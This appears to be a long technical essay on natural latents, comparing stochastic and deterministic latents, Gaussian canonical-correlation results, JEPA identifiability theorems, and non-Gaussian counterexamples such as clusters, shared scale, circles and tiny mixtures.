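The question matters in practice because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. The 2025 post suggests searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The balanced Gaussian latent and its two feeds are approximately such a trio. After finding a trio, researchers could look for the deterministic quantity behind it.

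That post, from August 2025, presented a proof that began by replacing Λ with a new sample drawn from its distribution given one view, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. The next steps were to find latents on which no error could be reduced without increasing another, and to merge values of Λ that led to the same predictions. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe working through the argument for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw, which was that the error introduced by one of the steps has no upper bound.

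They still thought the conclusion was true. For pairs of two-valued variables, they numerically compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the same sum for the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82, and searches over three-valued variables gave about 1.79. The exact solution was complicated even for two fair coin flips, where the best stochastic latent depended on a root of a sixth-degree polynomial.

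Alfred and Jeremy also pointed out three deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), a copy of X has H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has H(Y|X). A commenter showed by counterexample that these three are not enough to settle the question, because a stochastic latent's error can be less than any fixed fraction of the smallest of their errors. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are otherwise independent. The first k bits are an exact deterministic natural latent, but each of the three latents above has an error of k bits.

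The computer-checked proof of August 2026 has since settled the question for variables with finitely many values, with a factor of 96. Other proofs cover any finite number of views, with a factor that depends on the number. For two views, a later computer-checked result shows that the factor must be at least 1.948, so a proof with a factor much smaller than 96 may still be possible.

The result concerns the sum of the errors, and it fails if we also require the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a noisy copy of it. Let Λ equal X with probability 1% and be blank otherwise. Λ has 1% of the redundancy error of a full copy of X, and slightly less mediation error than a constant. A deterministic latent with as little mediation error as Λ can't be constant, and every non-constant one has at least the redundancy error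 of a full copy, which is 100 times that of Λ. Replacing 1% with a smaller probability makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

For Gaussian views, the 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents claimed that the tradeoff curve settles the question, with the deterministic errors at most a constant multiple of the stochastic ones. It promised the full argument for a later instalment. A direct calculation supports the claim. Adding the mediation error to the two redundancy errors on the curve gives

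log₂((1+ρ)/(1+r)) − ½ log₂(1−r²),

which is smallest at r = ½ if ρ is above one half. If ρ is one half or less, the constant latent gives the smallest total, and a constant is deterministic.

For stronger correlations, a deterministic latent can record which of several intervals X falls in. At ρ = 0.9, recording only whether X is above average leaves Bob with 0.45 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.65 bits of agreement unexplained, for a total of 1.10 bits. The best stochastic latent has a total of 0.55 bits. As ρ approaches 1, the deterministic latent needs more intervals, each about 3.6 times as wide as the standard deviation of X given Y. Its total then stays near 1.25 bits, compared with 0.62 for the best stochastic latent. In both cases the deterministic total is about twice the stochastic one. The totals for independent modes add, so the same construction works for views with many modes.

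The finite theorem also extends to Gaussian feeds. We can round each feed finely enough to lose almost none of the shared information, then apply the theorem to the rounded feeds. Knowing the original feeds instead of the rounded ones can only reduce the uncertainty about the resulting latent, and the mediation error grows by no more than the information lost in rounding. So the factor of 96 carries over, apart from an excess that finer rounding can make arbitrarily small.

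However, the deterministic latents are less elegant than the stochastic ones because a Gaussian distribution has no natural place for the interval boundaries. Moving all the boundaries slightly gives a different latent with almost the same errors, so two agents could each choose a good set of intervals and still disagree about where the boundaries are.

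## Why linear features suffice for Gaussian latents and only for them

Canonical correlation analysis considers only weighted sums, but a brain or a neural network can also compute nonlinear functions of what it observes. If a nonlinear function of Alice's feed matched Bob's better than any weighted sum does, a nonlinear learner would find different summaries from a linear one. When the views are jointly Gaussian, no nonlinear function can match better than the strongest linear mode, but one may match better than the weaker linear modes.

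### Why curved features match less well

Let X and Y be a Gaussian pair with mean 0, variance 1 and positive correlation ρ. Then

Y = ρX + √(1−ρ²) N,

where N is Gaussian noise with variance 1, independent of X. Given X = x, the average of Y is ρx, and the average of Y² − 1 is

ρ²x² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(x² − 1).

Passing from one view to the other therefore multiplies the straight-line feature by ρ but the squared feature by ρ², which is smaller.

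The Hermite polynomials x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on extend this to every degree. They are uncorrelated with one another when x follows a bell curve, and any feature with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The function exp(tx − t²/2) contains them all, because the coefficient of tᵏ/k! in its expansion is the polynomial of degree k, written He_k. Averaging exp(tY − t²/2) over the noise gives exp(ρtx − ρ²t²/2), which is the same function with ρt in place of t. Matching powers of t then gives

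E[He_k(Y) | X = x] = ρᵏ He_k(x).

Suppose Alice and Bob apply the same feature to their own numbers, and let w_k be the share of its variance at degree k. Their results have correlation

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add to 1, so this is a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. It equals ρ only when w₁ = 1, that is, when the feature is linear. A cube, for example, has 60% of its variance at degree 1 and 40% at degree 3, so with ρ = 0.9 the cubes of X and Y have a correlation of 0.83. Letting Alice and Bob choose different features can't raise the correlation above ρ, so the maximal correlation between Gaussian views is ρ_1.

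*A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (2012) covers a wider class of variable pairs than the Gaussian, in which the best features are a matching pair of polynomials of whichever degree has the strongest correlation. For Gaussian pairs that degree is always 1, so the best features are linear, but for other pairs it can be higher.

### When a square outranks a second mode

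With several modes, a feature can also multiply powers of different canonical variables. Its correlation is the product of the same powers of ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on. If Alice's canonical variables a₁ and a₂ have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 with Bob's, the six strongest features are these:

| Feature | Correlation across views |
|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 |
| a₁² − 1 | 0.81 |
| a₁³ − 3a₁ | 0.73 |
| a₂ | 0.70 |
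| a₁⁴ − 6a₁² + 3 | 0.66 |
| a₁a₂ | 0.63 |

A nonlinear learner that keeps two uncorrelated features and maximizes their total correlation will choose a₁ and its square. The square adds no information beyond a₁, and the learner misses the second mode completely. It would need four features to reach a₂. This problem comes from scoring features by correlation. The information bottleneck avoids it in the Gaussian case, where its best summaries are weighted sums plus noise.

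To rule the trap out, the weakest mode must have a higher correlation than the square of the strongest:

ρ_min > ρ_1².

This condition is hard to meet when the views are strongly related. If ρ_1 is 0.5, the weakest mode only needs a correlation above 0.25, but if ρ_1 is 0.99, it needs one above 0.98. In the stationary chain with per-step correlations of 0.99 and 0.8, 21 curved functions of the strong mode have higher correlations than the weak mode after one step. Adding more steps doesn't change this, because n steps raise every correlation to the nth power, which preserves their order.

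### Recovering latents from distorted observations

The Hermite argument also applies when neither view shows the Gaussian variables directly. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2025) studies two views, each an unknown one-to-one distortion of its own Gaussian latents. Nonlinear canonical correlation analysis trains a neural network on each view, whitens the outputs and maximises the total correlation between the two networks' outputs. A flexible enough network can undo any one-to-one distortion, so choosing a function of the observations amounts to choosing a function of the latents. If the gap condition holds and each network has as many outputs as there are latents, the best outputs equal the standardised latents up to a rotation. This is a form of linear identifiability, which means recovering the true latents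 up to an invertible linear map.

With ten Gaussian latents, a linear fit from the network's outputs explained 99.4% of the variance in the true latents. On rendered images of an object with seven varying properties, it explained about 98%. When Han and colleagues lowered the weakest correlation below the square of the strongest, the network failed to recover at least one direction, as the theory predicts. With a fixed set of samples, the explained variance passed 90% only when the set reached about 500,000 samples.

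A follow-up, *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026), lets shared latents enter each view through a different unknown mixing matrix, together with private noise. The mixing matrices can't be recovered, so the theorem guarantees recovery only of the subspace that carries the correlation. With three or more views, intersecting the subspaces from each pair isolates what all the views share, which is close to the idea of information present in many places at once. On average, the learned subspaces were within about 5 degrees of the true ones in synthetic data and 8 degrees in rendered images. A representation with unlimited dimensions would contain the subspace even without the gap condition, but real learners have limited dimensions, so the condition matters for them.

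### One network and two moments in time

Neural networks that learn from video and images often use a similar objective. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns similar representations for related observations, such as two frames of a video, without reconstructing their pixels. A network could do this trivially by giving every input the same output. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents that by pushing the distribution of outputs towards a standard Gaussian.

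Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, asked when such a network recovers the latents behind its observations. They write each observation as x = g(Λ), where g is unknown and can be highly nonlinear, and make three assumptions about how Λ changes into Λ′, the latents behind the second observation:

- independence: the latents are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the others;
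- stationarity: Λ and Λ′ have the same distribution;
- additive noise: Λ′_i = m_i(Λ_i) + η_i, where the noise η_i is independent of Λ_i.

In the Gaussian case each latent has variance 1 and m_i(Λ_i) = ρΛ_i, with the same ρ for every latent. Let h(Λ) be the network's output, written as a function of the latents, and suppose its N components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Expanding the square gives

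E‖h(Λ′) − h(Λ)‖² = 2N − 2 Σ_i E[h_i(Λ′) h_i(Λ)].

By the Hermite argument, no term in the sum can exceed ρ, so the loss is at least 2(1−ρ)N. It reaches that minimum only if h(Λ) = QΛ, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Alignment and whitening together therefore force the network to undo g up to Q.

Both parts of the objective are necessary. Rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin twists the latents into a spiral but leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. So a representation can be exactly Gaussian and still badly scramble the latents. The twist moves some nearby points apart, which increases the alignment loss.

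Equal values of ρ matter too. If they are unequal, the gap condition applies again, and the fastest-changing latent must fade less than twice as fast as the slowest. When Klindt and colleagues violated this condition, the network replaced the fast latent with the square of the slow one.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. If the loss exceeds the best linear value by δ, and the covariance of the outputs differs from the identity matrix by ε, then for some rotation Q

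E‖h(Λ) − QΛ‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1−ρ)).

Suppose training leaves the loss 1% above its minimum, with perfect whitening and ρ = 0.9. The bound is then 1.2% of the latents' total variance for ten latents and 13% for a thousand, because the squared term grows faster than the number of latents. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, but in high dimensions it requires very accurate training.

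### Why only Gaussian latents have this guarantee

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse: under their three assumptions, if every best representation is linear, the latents must be Gaussian. The proof treats a latent as a quantity z that drifts while receiving random kicks of constant strength K. If p is its density, the feature φ whose correlation fades most slowly satisfies

(K/p) (p φ′)′ = −λφ,

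where λ is the rate of fading. Suppose φ is a straight line, φ(z) = z after centring. Then φ′ = 1, and the equation becomes

K (log p)′ = −λz.

The logarithm of the density therefore has a slope proportional to −z, so it is a downward parabola and p is Gaussian. For any other density, the best feature still increases with z, but not linearly.

The stretching can be mild. For example, if a quantity diffuses between walls at −1 and 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere between them, its best feature is sin(πz/2), and a straight line explains 98.6% of the variance of that curve. The exact guarantee fails for this latent, but a researcher who fitted a straight line to the network's output would hardly notice the curvature.

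The converse, that linear features suffice only for Gaussian latents, also depends heavily on the assumption of additive noise. In the 2025 experiments of Han and colleagues, recovery was about as good for gamma, Poisson and binomial latents as for Gaussian ones, with an R² near 99%. Each view's latent was the sum of a shared part and a private part with the same distribution. Each part therefore averages half of any given sum, so the best prediction of the other view is a straight line whatever the distribution. But the noise around that line can depend on the sum. For Poisson counts, the standard deviation of the shared part is 1 when the sum is 4, but 5 when the sum is 100. The converse covers only systems whose noise has the same spread at every value, so it doesn't apply to cases like the Poisson one.

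Λ and Λ′ must also be jointly Gaussian; it is not enough for each to be Gaussian separately. Klindt and colleagues credit Siddharth Ancha with a counterexample, which reverses the sign of every latent value between −1 and 1, then multiplies all values by ρ and adds Gaussian noise as before. The latent's distribution stays Gaussian. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between its old and new values is only 0.54, but their squares still have a correlation of 0.81. A learner looking for the best feature would therefore choose the square and lose the sign. To rule out such jumps, the proof of the converse assumes continuous drift with noise of constant size.

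### Thousands of latents and a robot arm

In simulations with ρ = 0.95, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 Gaussian latents with an R² above 0.999. At 4,096 latents R² fell to 0.66, but a larger training batch restored it to 0.999. A linear fit from the raw observations reached only 0.73 to 0.78, so the distortion was nonlinear. The encoder's architecture matched the distortion, which guaranteed that the encoder could undo it. The experiment shows that training can find the right solution among many wrong ones, but not how easily a general-purpose network would find it.

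The training method can matter more than one would expect from the theorem. VICReg, which penalises departures from whitening without enforcing it exactly, matched LeJEPA up to 2,048 latents in these simulations. But it recovered about 15% of the variance of ten Gaussian latents in the 2025 experiments of Han and colleagues, which used default settings.

To test the converse, Klindt and colleagues varied the distribution of two latents from very heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. Recovery peaked at the Gaussian for all three training methods. The peak was broad for LeJEPA, which still recovered heavy-tailed latents well, while VICReg failed on them. These results fit a theorem about exact recovery, but they also show that a learner can recover latents well even when they are quite non-Gaussian.

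The most realistic test used images of a simulated robot arm, with the shoulder and wrist angles as the two latents. When the angles were Gaussian, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. The researchers then trained the network on pairs of frames of an arm moving under a trained control policy. The overall R², which measures how well the angles predict the representation, never exceeded 0.5. The representation predicted the angles better, with an R² of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist when the frames were eight steps apart.

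This is weak evidence about non-Gaussian latents in particular because, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the trajectories break several assumptions at once. The angles aren't Gaussian, the two joints have different correlations over time, and angles wrap around after a full turn. The researchers also scored every network on Gaussian arm positions, which put the networks trained on trajectories at a further disadvantage.

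Unequal correlations could explain part of the failure. At a gap of two frames, the shoulder's correlation is 0.999 and the wrist's is 0.996. The wrist's correlation is below the square of the shoulder's, 0.998, so by the Gaussian rule the network should ignore the wrist, and the wrist's R² was 0.01. At 32 frames the correlations are 0.959 and 0.928. The wrist's correlation is now above the square of the shoulder's, 0.920, as the rule requires, and the wrist's R² was 0.81. The match is loose near the threshold, since the rule narrowly predicts failure at eight frames.

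*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers variables that wrap around, such as angles. The configurations of a two-joint arm form a torus, the surface of a ring, and forcing them into a Gaussian shape can distort them. The uniqueness of the Gaussian doesn't carry over to all spaces that wrap around.

### The rotation that remains

Even perfect training leaves the unknown rotation Q. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be independent Gaussian latents with variance 1 and the same correlation ρ over time. Then

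(Λ₁ + Λ₂)/√2 and (Λ₁ − Λ₂)/√2

are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ over time. No statistic of the latents can distinguish the original pair from the mixed one.

Working in rotated coordinates is harmless for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues proved that a planner whose objective depends only on distances between states chooses the same actions in rotated coordinates as in the true ones. But a robot that has to slide a cup without moving the knife beside it has to identify which direction in its representation corresponds to the cup.

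The rotation is a larger problem for natural abstraction. According to Lang and colleagues, the universality hypothesis includes the claim that the abstractions most minds use form a roughly discrete set. That would exclude arbitrary weighted sums of a gear's rotation speed and temperature. Abstractions may vary slightly between minds under this claim, as long as different ones don't blend into each other. Gaussian latents with equal correlations blend completely, so they determine a subspace but no individual concepts. Learners with limited capacity may not even agree on a subspace. In a test with eight latents, a network with fewer than eight outputs kept a subspace with as many dimensions as it had outputs largely intact. When all the correlations are equal, the objective favours no such subspace over another, so two learners could keep different ones.

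Unequal correlations pick out axes, because canonical correlation analysis separates modes of different strength. A nonlinear learner with two outputs finds both modes only if the second correlation lies between ρ_1² and ρ_1. If ρ_1 = 0.9, that range is 0.81 to 0.9, and when the second correlation is close to 0.9, it takes a lot of data to tell the two modes apart. The axes also may not match familiar concepts. If friction makes fast gears hotter, speed and temperature are correlated, and the modes are mixtures of the two, with weights that depend on how accurately each view records them.

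Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals such as several voices recorded by several microphones, finds axes by looking for the least Gaussian directions, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. For example, two independent uniform variables with equal variance fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a Gaussian, is −1.2 along either axis and −0.6 along the diagonal, so the method picks the axes. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud with the same distribution along every direction, so the method cannot find the axes.

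Gaussianity thus guarantees linear recovery but also prevents the learner from identifying the individual latents. Moderately non-Gaussian latents might be more useful than either Gaussian or strongly non-Gaussian ones. Klindt and colleagues argue that if all the latents share the same non-Gaussian distribution and dynamics, whitening and alignment should recover a rotation of the stretched latents, though they leave a rigorous proof to future work. Because the stretched latents would still be independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis could then undo the rotation. The learner would recover individual concepts on slightly distorted scales, which seems closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires than an undistorted mixture.

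### Finding axes in the observations

If the distribution of the latents can't reveal the axes, the way the latents affect the observations might. This is the idea behind *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), which takes a representation that is correct up to rotation and looks for the rotation in which each latent affects as few observed variables as possible.

Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife's affects pixels 4 and 5. The true latents then have a total of five connections to the pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each mixed latent affects all five pixels, making ten connections. The rotation with the fewest connections therefore separates the cup from the knife.

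Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every latent, up to sign and order, if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't cancel in special ways. One set may contain another, as when a lamp affects every pixel and the cup only three. In practice the method estimates how the observations respond to small changes in the representation, then minimises the total size of those responses. It needs neither labels nor a network that reconstructs the images. In tests on synthetic data and on networks trained from pixels, it recovered the latents almost perfectly, while independent component analysis left them mixed. When two latents affected identical sets of variables, the method found the plane they span but not the latents themselves, as the theorem predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

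The condition can be restrictive. In the gear example, rotation speed and temperature both affect the motion of every atom, so an observer who records only atomic motions couldn't separate them this way. An observer who also has a heat-sensitive camera might be able to. Whether speed and temperature count as separate concepts would then depend on the observer's sensors, and two agents could rely on finding the same axes only if the same latents met the condition for both.

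A model can also separate latents by acting on the world. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that a JEPA can recover individual latents, each up to its own invertible transformation, if its actions change the latents' dynamics in sufficiently varied ways. For example, someone who can heat a gear without turning it has evidence that temperature and speed are separate, even if passive observation leaves them mixed.

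### Are high-level variables Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues give two reasons to expect Gaussian latents, which they describe as arguments rather than evidence. The first is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a good starting point for a modeller, but doesn't show that latents in the world are Gaussian. The second and stronger reason is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small, independent contributions approaches a Gaussian. The quantities that matter for a task are often aggregates of many microscopic ones.

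The theorem suits some abstractions well, such as the total energy in a small region of a gas at a fixed temperature, which is a sum over many molecules and has fluctuations close to Gaussian. But natural abstractions are supposed to be redundant, so the parts of the system aren't independent. Averaging over the parts makes the independent part of their variation Gaussian but doesn't change the distribution of the variation they share.

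For example, suppose a fair coin lands on +1 or −1, and each of 1,000 variables copies it with a 10% chance of error. Their average has two sharp peaks, at −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.019. Adding more variables makes the peaks sharper but doesn't bring the distribution closer to a bell curve. Similarly, if a gear's motor is always either off or at full speed, the gear's rotation speed has two values, no matter how many atoms we average over.

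Purposeful behaviour can also make latents less Gaussian. In the robot experiment, the trained policy kept the wrist mostly near two positions. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk, which would keep the latents closer to the distribution their theorem requires. A designer can do that for a robot in a simulator, but not for most of the text and video that people record.

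Where the central limit theorem applies, it supports one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis by making different learners more likely to recover the same space of high-level variables. But it weakens another part, because it removes the non-Gaussian structure that learners could have used to identify which directions in that space are separate concepts.

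## Same covariance, different answer: clusters, shared scale and circles

Two pairs of views can have the same covariances but differ in how much information they share and what that information is about. According to the *Introduction* to the 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, the universe is not even approximately jointly Gaussian, and the lessons for the general case are unclear. Some non-Gaussian cases are simple enough to work out in full, and they show which Gaussian conclusions hold more widely.

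### Two clusters

Suppose the room contains either an elephant or a piano, with equal chance. Let S be 1 for the elephant and −1 for the piano, and let each camera's feed be a single number:

X = 3S + N_X

Y = 3S + N_Y,

where the noises are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each feed has variance 10 and their covariance is 9, so ρ = 0.9. The Gaussian formula then gives 1.20 bits of shared information. But the feeds have only S in common, and S is a fair coin flip, so they can't share more than 1 bit. The true figure is 0.99 bits.

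The formula gives too high a value because it assumes a Gaussian pair, where every small change in Alice's number changes her prediction of Bob's. Here, once she knows it's an elephant, she should make the same prediction whether her reading is 2.5 or 3.5.

S explains all the dependence, so its mediation error is zero. Alice can guess S from the sign of her reading and be wrong only about once in 740 times. The redundancy error is 0.0055 bits on each side. For a Gaussian pair with the same covariance, any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.46 bits on at least one side, which is more than 80 times as large.

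An exact natural latent is still impossible, because noise can occasionally push an elephant's reading to any value. But the approximate latent is so good that this hardly matters. When kinds of thing are clearly distinct, the Gaussian model greatly underestimates how good a natural latent can be.

The clusters also solve the problem of where to put the boundaries of a deterministic latent. Recording only whether X is above zero gives a total error of less than 0.03 bits, compared with 1.10 bits for the Gaussian pair. If one agent puts the boundary at zero and another puts it at 1, they disagree on about 1% of readings, compared with about 12% in the Gaussian case.

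These results depend on the clusters being well separated. If the centres are 2 apart instead of 6, the correlation is 0.5 and the redundancy error of S is 0.24 bits, not much below the 0.29 bits for a Gaussian pair with that correlation.

The mismatch between correlation and information can be much larger. Peter Grassberger coauthored a 2004 paper claiming that variables with a given covariance always share at least as much information as the Gaussian formula gives. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrected this claim, which holds if each variable separately follows a bell curve but not in general.

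Their counterexample is a distribution with rare outliers. In 999 cases out of 1,000, X and Y both equal exactly 1. In the outliers, they are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The overall correlation is 0.99, so the Gaussian formula gives 2.83 bits of mutual information. The true value is 0.011 bits, all of it about whether the case is an outlier.

### One label, many modes

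With more than two categories, the rank of the cross-covariance can also be misleading. Let S be one of k equally likely categories, and let each view have k coordinates. In category j, coordinate j has mean √50 and the others have mean zero. Every coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. The centres of any two categories are 10 apart, so Alice and Bob almost never mistake one category for another.

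The k centres are the corners of a regular shape with k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. The cross-covariance therefore has rank k − 1, and all its modes have the same correlation,

ρ = (50/k) / (1 + 50/k).

| Categories | Modes | Correlation of each mode | Shared bits, Gaussian formula | Shared bits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.83 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
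| 100 | 99 | 0.33 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 10.0 |

The Gaussian formula overestimates the shared information when there are few categories and badly underestimates it when there are a thousand. With a thousand, each category is so rare that it contributes little to any covariance, even though either view identifies it almost perfectly.

With a hundred categories, a Gaussian analysis finds 99 equally mediocre modes and no good shared summary. An exact mediator for Gaussian views with those correlations would have redundancy errors of 20.5 bits on each side. The category label is also an exact mediator, but its redundancy error is only about 0.0001 bits. A researcher who kept only a few of the 99 modes would have to choose them arbitrarily, and could no longer tell many of the categories apart.

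The rank of the cross-covariance doesn't reliably equal the number of categories either. If the centres of ten clusters lie along a line, the rank is one. The rank depends on where the categories lie in the space of measurements, so it can differ from the number of concepts, which depends on how the data are distributed in that space.

### A shared scale

Views can also share information when every covariance between them is zero, as with successive values of the logistic map. Suppose two microphones record separate sources of noise, but the same unsteady power supply sets the volume of both. Then

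X = R N_X and Y = R N_Y,

where R is the common volume and N_X and N_Y are independent Gaussian noises. A loud moment in Alice's recording doesn't reveal whether Bob's signal is positive or negative, so the covariance is zero. But it does make a large value in Bob's recording more likely.

For one choice of R, the two recordings together follow a multivariate Student distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how much the volume varies, with smaller values meaning more variation. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the information that n coordinates in one view and m in the other share through the scale alone:

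f(ν) + f(ν + n + m) − f(ν + n) − f(ν + m),

where f(x) = ln Γ(x/2) − (x/2) ψ(x/2), Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. The table uses ν = 3 and also gives the redundancy error of R, which mediates exactly.

| Coordinates in each view | Canonical correlations | Shared bits | Redundancy error of R |
|---|---|---|---|
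| 1 | all 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10 | all 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 100 | all 0 | 2.21 | 0.49 |

A single coordinate is a poor guide to the volume, because its value could be small by chance even when the volume is high. A hundred coordinates together give a good estimate. Every part of each recording contains a little evidence about the same quantity, which is the kind of redundancy the natural abstraction hypothesis is about, but canonical correlation analysis does not detect it.

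A suitable change of variables turns the dependence into a correlation. With ten coordinates in each view, the logarithms of the two recordings' total power have a correlation of 0.81. Someone who already suspected a shared volume could therefore find it with linear methods, but the raw covariances give no reason to suspect one.

### One angle, two modes

Now suppose the cameras film a wheel with one painted spot on its rim. The wheel's angle θ is equally likely to have any value. Each camera records the spot's coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each.

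Sine and cosine are uncorrelated over a full turn, so the cross-covariance has rank two. Both canonical correlations are 0.98. The Gaussian model therefore finds two independent shared quantities, although θ alone fixes the position of the spot. The Gaussian formula gives 4.7 bits of shared information, but the true figure is about 3.4.

The redundancy error shows the same double counting. θ mediates exactly, and Bob's feed halves the variance of Alice's estimate of θ, so the error is about half a bit. For two Gaussian modes with these correlations, the error would be almost one bit. The half-bit result still holds for the wheel, but it applies per dimension of the concept, and the rank overstates the number of dimensions.

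A learner also can't reduce the rank to one by dropping a mode, because if it keeps only the cosine, it can't distinguish 30 degrees from −30 degrees. A circle needs two linear coordinates even though it is a one-dimensional curve. Researchers have found circular features inside language models too.

Other curved shapes can hide information from covariances altogether. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, tested the kind of reversible spiral twist that can scramble a network's Gaussian latents. It turns each point x in a plane by an angle v‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the point's distance from the origin. If Alice's point has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and one of them has a correlation of 0.8 with Bob's number, the spiral reduces the canonical correlation to

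0.8 / (1 + 4v²).

At v = 1, this is 0.16. The Gaussian formula then gives 0.02 bits, while the views still share 0.74.

### Labels and parameters

The half-bit redundancy error disappears for well-separated clusters, but a calculation in the 2026 series shows that it is not limited to Gaussian variables. Alice and Bob each see a separate run of rolls of the same biased die. The bias is the only thing their runs have in common, so it mediates exactly. Bob's run doubles Alice's data and roughly halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her about half a bit more information about the bias, as with two accurate cameras.

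The redundancy error is easy to compute exactly for a single unknown probability, such as the chance of rolling a six. If every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand, the error is 0.42 bits when each person sees ten rolls and 0.49 bits when each sees a hundred. An ordinary die has five free probabilities, because the six must add to one, so its error approaches 2.5 bits as the number of rolls grows.

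The same argument works for any regular parametric family, which roughly means that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameter and the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Some families are not regular, such as observations spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum. Doubling the number of observations then halves the likely error, whereas in a regular family it halves only the variance, and the redundancy error approaches one bit.

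Discrete labels behave in the opposite way to continuous parameters. In the two-cluster example, giving each camera a second independent reading reduces the redundancy error of S about a hundredfold, from 0.0055 to 0.00005 bits. With more evidence, each observer soon becomes nearly certain of the label and the other has almost nothing to add, whereas an estimate of a continuous parameter can always be refined further.

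So the Gaussian results seem a reasonable guide to quantities such as temperature, rotation speed or the bias of a die, but a poor guide to kinds such as elephants and pianos. The die calculation is weaker than Sula and Gastpar's Gaussian theorem in that it gives only the error of the bias itself, whereas the theorem rules out a better exact mediator of any kind.

Rounding a parameter can turn it into something like a label. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) treats a die's bias as a natural latent if we specify it only to reasonable precision. In the earlier example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times for Alice and 1,000 times for Bob, the two batches share about 3.9 bits.

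| Deterministic latent, from Alice's batch | Bob's uncertainty about it | Agreement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Whether heads are in the majority | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the share of heads | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |

Finer rounding explains more but is harder for Bob to reproduce. The two-cluster world has no such tradeoff, because the gap between the clusters provides a natural level of precision.

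### Tiny mixtures

Clusters make good natural latents possible, but they create a problem for two agents whose predictions differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how the translation theorem can then fail.

Suppose a channel receives a million random bits, X, and outputs a million bits, Y. It either copies its input perfectly or outputs random bits that are independent of the input. Alice is almost certain that it copies, and gives independence a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Bob is almost certain that the output is independent of the input, and gives copying a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

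The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average evidence, in bits, that data from one would provide against the other. Alice's and Bob's distributions are about 50 bits apart in each direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits going through the channel.

Under Alice's distribution, X is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is about 10⁻⁹ bits because Y almost certainly reveals it. Under Bob's distribution, a constant is a natural latent, with no redundancy error and a mediation error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. Both latents are nearly perfect, but Alice's contains a million bits about the channel and Bob's contains none.

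Making the two agents more confident doesn't make their latents more similar. If each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, and the channel carries N bits, the divergence is about M bits and the errors are about N/2ᴹ. Each extra bit of divergence halves the errors, but the latents still differ by N bits. So there can be no general theorem that agents with a small divergence have similar natural latents.

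How worrying this is depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small disagreement. Alice and Bob make almost opposite predictions about whether the output will match the input, and a single test message would show who is right. Readers of the post argued that a large change in concepts is the right response to evidence like that. A short scientific paper can overturn a theory of the brain, though it contains far less information than the brain. One reader suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent, rather than look for one latent that covers the mixture.

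This objection is fairly strong for the channel example. But the theory still needs a measure of disagreement by which people and AI systems count as close, and the example shows that a small divergence isn't enough.

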